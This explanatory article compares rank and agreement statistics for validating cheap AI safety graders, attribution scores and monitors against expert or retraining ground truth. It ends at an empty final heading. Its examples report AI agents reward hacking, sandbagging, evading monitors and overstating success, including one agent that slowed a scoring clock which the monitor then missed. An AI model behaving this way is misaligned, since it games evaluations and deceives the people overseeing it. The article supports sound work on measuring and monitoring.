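# Choosing agreement statistics for checking cheap AI safety measures against costly ground truth

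## What proxies and oracles are, and why their agreement is measured

AI safety researchers spend much of their effort on measurement. They want to know how often a model deceives its users, which training examples taught it a harmful habit, or which of yesterday's sessions a person should read. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed test suites, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. For many of these questions, researchers have a measurement they trust, such as an expert's verdict after reading a whole transcript, but it costs too much to apply to every item. So they apply a cheaper measurement to every item, apply the trusted one to a sample, and report how closely the two match.

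The proxy is the cheap measurement being tested, and the oracle is the costly measurement used as ground truth. An agreement statistic is a number that summarises how well the two match on items that have both scores. The word "oracle" describes a role and does not imply that the measurement is correct, since experts disagree with one another and two training runs on the same data rarely produce the same model.

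### Graders, attribution scores and monitors

A grader, which many papers call a judge, is a language model that scores another model's outputs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source tool from the AI company Anthropic that uses one. The tool takes a description of a behaviour, such as sabotage during a long task, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and runs a model through them. A grader then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. The accompanying benchmark covered four behaviours and 16 models, with three suites of 100 transcripts for each combination, or 19,200 transcripts in all. To check the grader, the researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand. The grader's score is the proxy here, and the hand label is the oracle.

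An attribution score estimates how much a training example or a model component contributed to a behaviour. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used such scores to study emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. They scored each harmful example, filtered the data by score, and trained again. The retrained model behaved noticeably better or worse depending on which examples remained, as it should if the scores are sound. A plain harmfulness score, which ignores the model's internals, also identified consequential examples, so both scores were workable proxies for the same oracle.

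Other researchers retrain on random subsets of the training data instead. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a procedure in which they draw many subsets of equal size, train a model on each, and compare each model's outputs with those the attribution scores predict. Training is partly random, so the target is the average output that many runs on the same subset would give.

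A monitor scores a model's activity so that someone can review or stop suspicious cases. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, built a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks, partly to test its own monitors. The monitors look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. They give each transcript a score from 0 to 10. The oracle is human review by contractors and staff, who checked 2,690 transcripts. METR presumes the other 8,229 are benign but expects 6% of those labels, or nearly 500, to be wrong. It tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts.

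### What the oracle costs

The expense is easiest to see in attribution. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, define the influence of a training document on a response as the change in the response when the document is absent from training:

I(i, j) = ‖f_i(θ) − f_i(θ₋ⱼ)‖

Here f_i is the response to query i, θ is the parameters of the original model, and θ₋ⱼ is those of a model trained without document j. Each document needs its own training run. Dividing credit exactly among all the documents would take far more runs, because documents can affect the response in combination. The Shapley value, which averages a document's contribution over every possible subset of the data, takes 2ⁿ training runs for n documents, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Bergson* (2026), the paper behind an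 open-source attribution library, rules it out even for tiny datasets, and the library's own check uses hundreds of runs.

Researchers therefore estimate influence without retraining, commonly as gᵢᵀH⁻¹gⱼ. The gradients gᵢ and gⱼ measure how the model's error on the query and on the document changes with each parameter, and the Hessian H measures how such gradients change as the parameters move. Even with an approximate Hessian, Anders and colleagues needed about an hour on 16 NVIDIA V100 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one prompt, on a model with roughly a billion parameters. If the time grows in proportion to the number of documents, scoring a billion documents for one prompt would take more than a year on the same processors, and the result would still only approximate retraining.

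In their experiments, they treated this estimate as the more trusted measurement and compared it with a plain word-matching search, whose results partly agreed with it. The same estimate can therefore be an oracle for a measurement that takes less work to obtain and a proxy for one that takes more.

There can be too much material for humans to review. CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it infeasible for people to check every transcript from its evaluations for cheating, so it used AI reviewers. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the 2026 Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and 1.2 million file fragments. The proxy in this case, analysis by AI models, was itself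 expensive. It cost METR roughly $400,000, and METR warned that the models may have made errors its staff had not caught.

### Labels, sets and rankings

Proxy and oracle do not always produce the same kind of output, and this limits which statistics apply. In the simplest case, each item gets one label from each. *DailySafe*, a benchmark of everyday conversations that include images, used Claude Opus 5.5 as a grader to make one yes-or-no decision on safety and another on helpfulness. *DailySafe* (2026) reports that in a manual audit of 300 conversations, the grader matched the auditors on 269 safety decisions and 264 helpfulness decisions, and on both in 261 conversations. These figures may be slightly too high, because the auditors rechecked only the disagreements, which can add matches but not remove them.

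Other comparisons are between two rankings. An item's rank is its position when all items are sorted by their score on a measurement, from highest (rank 1) to lowest. Anders and colleagues had two such rankings of the same 100,000 documents. The items can also be groups of documents. When researchers retrain on random subsets, they rank the subsets, so a good result is evidence about groups of examples more than about any one example.

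METR's monitors are an example of comparing a ranking with a set. Their scores rank the transcripts, while the reviewers' labels only mark whether each one shows the behaviour. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) also covers the reverse case, in which an unordered set of flagged items is checked against a ranked reference.

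Coarse scores produce ties, where several items have the same score and cannot be ranked against each other. If forty transcripts are graded in whole numbers from 1 to 10, some must tie. METR found that its monitors rarely used scores between the extremes of 0 and 10, which leaves large groups tied at each extreme. If 200 transcripts share the top score and reviewers have time for only 50, the scores do not help them choose which 50 to read.

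### Errors and base rates

A proxy produces a false positive, or false alarm, when it flags an item that the oracle clears, and a false negative, or miss, when it passes an item that the oracle would flag. In a clear miss from METR's examples, an agent asked to speed up a program replaced the clock that the scoring script relied on with one that ran a thousand times too slow. The monitor gave the transcript a score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had not tried to cheat.

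A stricter monitor usually misses less misbehavior but raises more false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both error rates on 3,010 annotated samples and found this trade-off in most of the monitors it tested. METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging when set to raise false alarms on 5% of benign transcripts. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking but only around 80% of the sandbagging.

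False negatives are harder to measure than false positives. Reviewers who read only the items a monitor flags can find its false positives but not its false negatives, which are among the items they didn't read. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real-world traffic.

The practical meaning of an error rate depends on the base rate, the share of the whole population that is truly positive. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in a similar share. METR's reviewers found some behaviour of interest in 62% of the transcripts they checked, but METR had searched for such cases and prompted models to produce many of them, and it warns against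 reading its label frequencies as base rates. The table applies one monitor, with METR's error rates for reward hacking, to two imaginary populations of 10,000 sessions.

| | Half the sessions are bad | 2% of the sessions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions | 5,000 | 200 |
| Bad sessions caught (87%) | 4,350 | 174 |
| Good sessions flagged (5%) | 250 | 490 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 95% | 26% |

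A low base rate also inflates simple agreement. If 2% of sessions are bad, a monitor that never flags anything agrees with the oracle 98% of the time. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) compared a grader with the author's own labels and found that, for most types of label, agreement was at best barely better than a constant answer would have achieved, even though the grader had received a description of the expected behaviour for each item.

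### What people do with an agreement figure

Some researchers measure agreement to choose between proxies. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 models as graders on their 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores. *Concept Influence* (2026) compared attribution methods by removing each method's highest-scoring examples, retraining, and measuring how much a harmful trait decreased. Only the order of the candidates matters for this kind of choice, so a statistic that understates every proxy's agreement by the same amount doesn't affect it.

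Judging whether a proxy is good enough requires an absolute standard, and a common one is how well people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) checked its graders against three human annotators on 80 samples. The graders agreed with the humans at least as well as the humans agreed with one another, and the paper concludes that its scoring is a reliable proxy for human safety judgements. However, this standard is easier to meet when the humans are less consistent. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labelled 320 responses and a second independently labelled 100 of those. On one type of label, the grader's agreement with the expert was 0.52 and the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.54, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the grader did about as well as a person even though neither agreement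 was high.

A third use is to set a threshold, the score at which someone acts. CAISI reports cases in which its AI reviewers' average confidence is at least 5 out of 10, and Gupta and colleagues count a behaviour as present from a score of 7. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of transcripts, set its threshold accordingly, and accepted the resulting misses. Errors far from the threshold don't change what gets flagged, so a transcript that deserves a 2 but receives a 3 stays unflagged.

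Finally, a proxy can decide the order in which people or costlier tools examine items. Anders and colleagues propose using word-matching search to collect candidate documents and the influence estimate to refine the list. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, and then human responders. If an early stage ranks an item too low, later stages may never examine it.

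### Four views of what to measure

Researchers who agree on all of this still disagree about which number to report. Some prefer to correlate the full rankings, so that every item counts equally. Others measure only success at the top, arguing that nobody acts on the rest. A third group uses top-weighted overlap, which includes the lower ranks but gives them less weight. Still others measure the outcome of the decision, such as how much filtering a dataset reduced misbehaviour or how many bad sessions reviewers found for the money spent.

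These views can lead to different choices of proxy because proxies make mistakes in different places. Suppose one monitor ranks thousands of harmless transcripts sensibly but leaves the few dangerous ones somewhere in the middle, while a second puts the dangerous ones first and orders the rest at random. Correlation over the whole ranking can favour the first monitor, though a team with time to read only fifty transcripts would be far better off with the second. Agreement at the top of the ranking can also mislead, because two attribution methods may select different training examples and still reduce misbehaviour equally after retraining. This leaves open which of these differences an agreement statistic should register, and whether the answer depends on the use.

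## The statistics, and an example in which they disagree

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau measure correlation across the whole ranking, while top-k overlap and reciprocal rank measure success at the top. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) and AP correlation give more weight to the top ranks. A small invented example shows how much these six statistics can differ on the same data.

Suppose an expert reads ten transcripts and ranks them by harm, from transcript 1 (most harmful) to transcript 10 (least harmful). This ranking is the oracle. Three proxies rank the same transcripts.

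| | Order, most harmful first | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 | |
| Proxy A | 1 2 3 10 9 8 7 6 5 4 | Top three exact, the rest reversed |
| Proxy B | 2 3 4 5 6 1 7 8 9 10 | Worst transcript in sixth place, the others in order |
| Proxy C | 3 2 1 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 | Top three reversed, the rest exact |

Proxy B gives reasonable results for nine transcripts but is badly wrong on the one that matters most. This error is a milder version of the METR monitor's miss in the tampered-clock case.

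### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists of ranks. It equals 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and it averages 0 when they are unrelated. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, gives the short formula that holds when no items are tied:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

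Here n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between item i's two ranks. Squaring gives one large displacement more weight than several small ones. Proxy B moves transcript 1 five places, which adds 25 to the sum, and transcripts 2 to 6 one place each, which adds 5. The total is 30, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 30)/(10 × 99) = 0.82. The squared differences add up to 112 for proxy A and 8 for proxy C, so their ρ values are 0.32 and 0.95.

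Because rho squares the differences in rank, moves near the bottom of a long list can outweigh moves near the top. A document that moves from rank 1 to rank 100 adds 9,801 to the sum, while one that moves from rank 60,000 to rank 61,000 adds a million, though nobody would care about either of those lower positions. Anders and colleagues decided against rho for their rankings of 100,000 documents partly because the bottom ranks would dominate it.

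Kendall's tau counts pairs. A pair of items is concordant if both rankings put the two in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Without ties, the formula is:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Ten transcripts make 45 pairs. Proxy C has three pairs in the wrong order (1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3) and the other 42 in the right order, so τ = (42 − 3)/45 = 0.87. Proxy B has five pairs in the wrong order, one for each transcript it places above transcript 1, so τ = 0.78. Proxy A reverses the order of its last seven transcripts, which puts 21 pairs in the wrong order, so τ = 0.07.

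Tau is easier to interpret when converted to the percentage of pairs ordered correctly. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in language model evaluation, shows that without ties, tau equals twice the share of correctly ordered pairs, minus 1. Proxy A orders 53% of pairs correctly, barely more than the 50% expected by chance, while B orders 89% correctly and C 93%. For rankings with ties, *LexRubric* uses a corrected version of tau.

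C comes first on both statistics, B second and A a distant third. Neither statistic gives extra weight to the three most harmful transcripts, which A gets exactly right.

### Top-k overlap and reciprocal rank

Top-k overlap ignores everything below a chosen depth k:

top-k overlap = (number of items in both top-k lists) / k

Proxy B's top three are transcripts 2, 3 and 4. Two of them are also in the oracle's top three, so the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. Proxies A and C both score 1, even though C ranks the top three in reverse order. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, object to the measure because two lists can agree perfectly on it while ranking their top items in opposite orders.

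The choice of k can change the result. At k = 1, proxy A scores 1 and the others score 0. At k = 3, A and C both score 1. At k = 5, C still scores 1, B scores 0.8, and A drops to 0.6 because it ranks the two least harmful transcripts fourth and fifth. A researcher who chose k after seeing these scores could make either A or C look best.

How much agreement a given overlap shows also depends on the length of the lists. Two unrelated rankings of n items share k/n of their top k on average. For the top three of ten transcripts that is 0.3, so proxy B's 0.67 is only about twice what chance would give. Anders and colleagues found an 11% overlap between the top 100 documents of their word-matching search and those of their influence estimate for the model OLMo2-1B. That is about a hundred times the 0.1% that chance would give.

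The two depths can differ. Anders and colleagues also counted how many of one method's top 100 documents were in the other's top 1,000. They found 34% of the word-matching search's top 100 in the influence estimate's top 1,000, and 28% of the influence estimate's top 100 in the word-matching search's top 1,000. This version suits a team that can check more items than it hopes to find. In the ten-transcript example, the oracle's top three are all among proxy B's first six, so a team with time to read six transcripts would find all three by using B.

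Reciprocal rank measures how soon someone who reads down the proxy's list finds what they want:

reciprocal rank = 1 / (position of the first item sought)

The US standards agency NIST used reciprocal rank to score systems that answer questions with a ranked list of responses. Under NIST's *QA Track Scoring Metric*, a system earns the reciprocal of the rank of its first correct response, or 0 if it returns none, and its overall score is the mean over all questions. In this example, the item sought is transcript 1. Proxy A ranks it first and scores 1, C ranks it third and scores 0.33, and B ranks it sixth and scores 0.17.

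The reciprocal rank scale is very uneven. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) explains that a fall from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, as much as a fall from second place to not being found. The score also depends on which transcripts count as a find. If any of the oracle's top three counts, all three proxies score 1, because each ranks one of them first. Reciprocal rank penalises proxy B only when the search is specifically for transcript 1.

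### Rank-biased overlap

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced RBO to compare lists that may be incomplete or have only some items in common, such as the results of two search engines. Instead of choosing one depth, it takes the overlap at every depth and averages these values with weights that shrink as the depth grows:

RBO = (1 − p) × (a₁ + p a₂ + p² a₃ + p³ a₄ + …)

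Here a_d is the top-d overlap, and p is the persistence, a number between 0 and 1. The overlap at depth 1 has weight 1 − p, and each later weight is p times the one before it. A low p concentrates the weight on the first few positions, and a high p spreads it out.

Persistence (p) can be interpreted by imagining a reader who compares two lists from the top and may stop after any item. Such a reader compares 5 items on average when p is 0.8, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95, according to *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024). Anders and colleagues use the same relation to choose p. For someone who cares about the top d items, they set p = 1 − 1/d, which gives 0.99 for the top 100.

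Some of the weight lies beyond that depth. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (2013), which applied RBO to the labels people attach to web content, reports that the first 10 ranks have 86% of the weight at p = 0.9, as do the first 50 at p = 0.98. The overlaps at depths 1 to 10 have only 65% of the weight at p = 0.9. The first 10 ranks have more because items in them also count towards the overlap at every greater depth.

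Researchers choose p in different ways. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) derives a p of about 0.9 from data on how often people click on results at each position. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses 0.8 in a benchmark for reward models, which score a language model's answers.

The overlaps for the three proxies, rounded to two decimals, are as follows.

| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
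|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Proxy B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proxy C | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

RBO is quickest to calculate by hand by starting from a perfect score of 1 and subtracting the missing overlap at each depth, multiplied by that depth's weight. Proxy C has no overlap at depth 1, half at depth 2, and full overlap after that. At p = 0.9 the first two depths have weights of 0.1 and 0.09, so C's score is 1 − 0.1 − 0.045 = 0.855. At p = 0.98 the weights are 0.02 and 0.0196, so its score is 1 − 0.02 − 0.0098 = 0.970. The same method gives 0.886 and 0.965 for proxy A, and 0.797 and 0.955 for proxy B.

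These figures depend on how we treat the overlap beyond depth 10, because the formula has infinitely many terms and there are only ten transcripts. Both lists contain the same ten items, so the overlap at depth 10 is 1, and the calculation above keeps it at 1 for every greater depth. The formula in *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* also carries the last observed overlap forward. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), a study of the sources and brands that appear in AI search results, instead counts the overlap beyond the end of the shorter list as 0, which gives a lower bound.

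The two conventions can give very different numbers. If everything beyond depth 10 counts as 0, two identical lists of ten score only 0.65 at p = 0.9 and 0.18 at p = 0.98. This lowers all three proxies' scores by the same amount, so their order does not change, but an RBO value is hard to interpret unless the paper states both p and the convention.

### AP correlation

Yilmaz and colleagues designed AP correlation because tau gives errors among the best systems no more weight than errors among the worst. They illustrate this with eight search systems, numbered from best to worst. One cheap evaluation method ranks them 4 3 1 2 5 6 7 8, which misorders the best four, and another ranks them 1 2 3 4 8 7 5 6, which misorders the worst four. Tau is 0.64 for both methods, but AP correlation is 0.24 for the first and 0.77 for the second.

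The name comes from average precision, a standard score for search engines. To calculate the statistic, one goes down the proxy's list from the second position. At each position i, one looks at the items above and counts how many of them the oracle also ranks above the item at i. Call this count cᵢ. The shares cᵢ/(i − 1) are then averaged and rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

τ_AP = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ cᵢ/(i − 1) − 1, with i running from 2 to n

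The top of the list matters more because items there are compared with fewer others. The item at position 2 has only one item above it, so a single wrong pair reduces its share to 0. The item at position 10 has nine above it, so a single wrong pair reduces its share by only 1/9.

Proxy B's list has transcript 3 in second place, correctly below transcript 2, so the share there is 1. It is also 1 at positions 3, 4 and 5. Transcript 1 is at position 6, and none of the five transcripts above it belongs there, so the share is 0. The last four positions have shares of 1. The shares add up to 8, and τ_AP = (2/9) × 8 − 1 = 0.78. Proxy C has shares of 0 at positions 2 and 3, so its shares add up to 7 and it scores 0.56. Proxy A scores 0.33, so proxy B has the highest τ_AP of the three.

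Of the statistics as defined here, only AP correlation and reciprocal rank can change when the two lists trade places. When AP correlation is computed down the oracle's list, each transcript after the first gets the share of more harmful transcripts that the proxy also places above it. For proxy B, this share is 0 at transcript 2, because B places transcript 1 below it. The shares for transcripts 3 to 6 are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, and those for the last four are 1. They add up to 6.72, which gives B a score of 0.49. Proxies A and C keep their scores of 0.33 and 0.56, so C now scores highest.

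Yilmaz and colleagues define the statistic as calculated by going down the estimated list, which here is the proxy's. When neither list is the reference, they suggest calculating it down each list and averaging the two values. The average is 0.64 for B, 0.56 for C and 0.33 for A, so B ranks first again.

### The results side by side

The last column of the table shows what a proxy would score on average if it put the ten transcripts in random order.

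| Statistic | A | B | C | Random order | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.32 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0 | C |
| Kendall's tau | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0 | C |
| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.30 | A and C |
| Reciprocal rank of transcript 1 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.29 | A |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.886 | 0.797 | 0.855 | 0.651 | A |
| RBO, p = 0.98 | 0.965 | 0.955 | 0.970 | 0.915 | C |
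| AP correlation, down the proxy's list | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0 | B |
| AP correlation, down the oracle's list | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 | C |

Each proxy comes first on at least one statistic, so someone could cite a recognised measure in support of any of the three. The statistics disagree because they weight errors differently, not because of noise or a small sample, since all ten transcripts have exact ranks from each proxy and from the ground truth. Proxy A makes no errors in the top three and many below, which hardly affects reciprocal rank or RBO at p = 0.9 but lowers tau sharply. Proxy C makes only three pairwise errors, all of them among the most harmful transcripts.

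The numbers in different rows are not on a common scale. A random order averages 0.915 on this version of RBO and 0 on rho, so Proxy B's RBO of 0.955 does not indicate closer agreement than its rho of 0.82. Even a complete reversal of the oracle's ranking would score 0.88 on RBO at p = 0.98, because depths beyond 10, where the overlap is always 1, have 82% of the weight. With such a short list, a high p gives every proxy a high RBO.

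### Why the choice of p changes the winner

Proxy C loses overlap at depths 1 and 2, and proxy A loses overlap at depths 4 to 9. Raising p moves weight from the shallow depths to the deeper ones, so it raises C's RBO relative to A's. A has the higher RBO when p is below about 0.948, and C does when p is above it. Proxy B has a lower RBO than both at every value of p.

Under the rule p = 1 − 1/d, the changeover corresponds to a reader who cares about the top 19 items, which is more than the list contains. A researcher who applied the rule to any depth from 2 to 10 would therefore choose A. One who copied p = 0.98 from a study of much longer lists would choose C, perhaps without noticing that this value of p had determined the choice.

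*Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* reports essentially the same results for different values of p, as long as p was not below 0.5. This is only partly reassuring, because the paper compared real data with random data and the gap between them was large. Proxies A and C are close together and make their errors at different depths, so a modest change in p can reverse the result. Checking a few values of p takes little effort and shows whether it does.

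### How a top-weighted statistic can favour proxy B

AP correlation is meant to penalise errors near the top, yet it gives the highest score to proxy B, which ranks the most harmful transcript, transcript 1, sixth. This happens because the proxy's list defines the top. When AP correlation is calculated down that list, the misplaced transcript lowers only the share at the position where the proxy put it. Proxy B therefore gets a share of 0 at position 6 and a share of 1 at every other position.

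If a proxy moves transcript 1 and keeps the others in order, its AP correlation read down the proxy's list is 0.78 wherever transcript 1 ends up, whether second, sixth or last. Kendall's tau, which has no top-weighting, falls from 0.96 to 0.78 to 0.60 across those three positions. AP correlation read down the oracle's list also falls, from 0.78 to 0.49 to 0.37.

| Position of transcript 1 in the proxy's list | 2 | 6 | 10 |
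|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| AP correlation, down the proxy's list | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| AP correlation, down the oracle's list | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

This also means that comparing AP correlation with tau does not always show where a proxy goes wrong. Yilmaz and colleagues show that AP correlation equals tau on average when errors are spread evenly over the list, and falls below tau when errors are more common near the top. The comparison correctly places proxy C's errors near the top, since its AP correlation is 0.56 and its tau is 0.87. For proxy B both are 7/9, which would suggest evenly spread errors, but its one error concerns the most harmful transcript. Yilmaz and colleagues caution that the inference can fail for some patterns of error.

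Other weighted versions of tau can have the same problem as AP correlation. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) treats AP correlation as one of a family of these statistics, in which each pair of items has a weight that depends on the items' positions. *Personalized RewardBench* uses another member of the family, which gives the pair at positions i and j a weight of 1/(i + j). In a list of ten, the top pair has a weight of 1/3 and the bottom pair has 1/19. If the positions come from the proxy's list, proxy B scores 0.76 and proxy C scores 0.68. If they come from the oracle's list, B drops to 0.55 and C stays at 0.68, so the winner changes as it did with AP correlation.

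Each direction is sensitive to a different mistake. Suppose a fourth proxy puts the harmless transcript 10 first and leaves the others in order, which is a false alarm at the very top. AP correlation is then 0.37 down the proxy's list and 0.78 down the oracle's list. Putting transcript 1 last instead swaps the two scores. A false alarm therefore lowers the score more than a missed case does when reading down the proxy's list, and less when reading down the oracle's. A team that fears missed cases more than wasted reading time would want the oracle's list to set the weights, although Yilmaz and colleagues defined the statistic in the other direction.

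## The case for correlation over the whole ranking

Anyone using a top-weighted statistic must decide how much weight to give the top of the ranking and which ranking defines the top. Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau require neither decision. That helps when the people who validate a proxy don't know how others will use it, which is common with published tools and datasets.

### Why every position might matter

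Anthropic's Bloom tool reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so only errors that cross the threshold affect this figure. Gupta and colleagues also let users report the average score, in which a mistake on a mild transcript counts as much as one on a severe transcript. If every transcript in a suite deserves a 2 and the grader gives half of them a 4, the share above the threshold stays at zero but the average rises from 2 to 3. Someone who validated the grader only on severe cases would miss this error.

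Both ends of an attribution ranking can be useful. The highest scores mark training examples that encouraged a behaviour, which a developer might remove. The lowest scores can be strongly negative and mark examples that discouraged the behaviour, which a developer might keep or add to. A statistic that measures agreement only at the top of the ranking gives no information about the examples at the bottom.

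Full-rank statistics also make more use of expensive labels. Forty labelled transcripts form 780 pairs, and every pair contributes to tau. If the proxy swaps two neighbouring transcripts, tau changes by less than 0.003. Top-5 overlap ignores most such swaps but can change by 0.2 when a transcript drops from fifth place to sixth, so one debatable label can change top-5 overlap much more than it changes tau. Tau's stability is useful only if the other 35 transcripts are relevant to the question, because tau can estimate overall agreement precisely without revealing that the proxy fails on the few worst cases.

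Finally, rho and tau have a familiar scale. Both average 0 for unrelated rankings of any length, and neither has a k or p to choose, so a reader can interpret a rho of 0.8 without knowing the researchers' settings. The value still depends on the sample. The same grader will usually get a higher rho on transcripts that range from harmless to extreme than on borderline ones, because the varied transcripts are easier to put in order.

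### How the linear datamodeling score works

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) because they were dissatisfied with existing tests of attribution methods. Inspecting the top-ranked training examples by eye is subjective. Measuring the effect of removing each example is too expensive at scale, as are Shapley values. A practical task, such as finding mislabelled data, may give results that depend too much on the details of that task. They proposed testing whether attribution scores predict what happens when the training set changes:

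1. Draw m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size.
2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on one query.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Calculate Spearman's rho between the m predictions and the m recorded outputs.
5. Do the same for other queries, using the same retrained models, and average the correlations.

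For a single query z, the formula is:

LDS(τ, z) = ρ( f(z; θ(Sⱼ)), Σ τᵢ(z) ), calculated over the subsets S₁ to Sₘ

Here τᵢ(z) is the score of training example i for the query, the sum runs over the examples in Sⱼ, and f(z; θ(Sⱼ)) is the output of the model trained on Sⱼ. (This τ is an attribution score and has nothing to do with Kendall's tau.)

Suppose six training examples have scores of 5, 3, 1, 0, −1 and −2 for a query that invites a harmful answer. A higher score means the example makes the harmful answer more likely. Five subsets of three examples might give these invented results.

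| Examples in the subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Harmful answers after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4 | 2 | 40% | 3 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | 55% | 2 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 4 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 5 | 10% | 5 |

Two subsets are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. The ranking of random subsets is useful only for testing the scores.

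Park and colleagues describe LDS as "not tied to a specific task or modality". In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) also consider it application-agnostic. They contrast it with tests based on detecting wrong labels or selecting data, which they think give only a partial picture of a method's quality. But LDS has its own task, predicting the effect of removing training data at random, and a method that does this well may not do well at other tasks.

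### LDS in current use

The random subsets don't depend on the attribution method, so one set of retrained models can test any number of methods. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses published results from 100 models, each trained on half of the data, for every method it compares. A test that removes each method's highest-scoring examples needs new training runs for each method. Training the initial set of models still takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues, who used 50 retrained models per experiment, say this makes such metrics impractical for tuning a method's settings, although corrections in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* reduce the number of runs.

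A shared statistic also helps researchers explain one another's results. TRAK, the attribution method that Park and colleagues introduced alongside LDS, compresses gradients into fewer dimensions. Its LDS sometimes fell when they kept more dimensions, though the extra information ought to help. Wang and colleagues varied several settings together and traced the problem to regularisation, a term that stabilises the calculation. TRAK needed more regularisation when it kept more dimensions, and once they tuned it, keeping more dimensions raised LDS.

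Rank correlation suits scores whose sizes are unreliable. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that TRAK's linear approximation of the model introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Rank correlation doesn't penalise a method that predicts every effect to be ten times too large. It therefore can't reveal that error, which matters to a developer who needs to know how much misbehaviour a filter will remove.

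LDS can also refer to different calculations in different papers. Park and colleagues correlate across retrained models for each query. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, correlate across queries for each retrained model. A method that gives every training example the same score for a given query, with higher scores for harder queries, contains no information about which training data matters. It could still do well when the correlation is across queries, by predicting which ones any model is likely to get wrong. When the correlation is across retrained models, the method's prediction for a query would be the same for every training subset, so the correlation would be undefined.

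Evidence on the stability of LDS is mixed. Park and colleagues report that the average correlation converges fairly quickly and that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough in practice, though this remark covers only LDS and doesn't compare it with a top-k statistic. Kreer and colleagues ran their experiment five times with different random seeds and found that LDS varied substantially between runs, while the three leading methods stayed consistent with one another within each run. They suggest that either LDS is unreliable or influence functions fail to capture the true effect of individual examples. Either way, comparing methods within one experiment is safer than comparing LDS values from different papers.

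### Anthropic's check of Bloom's graders

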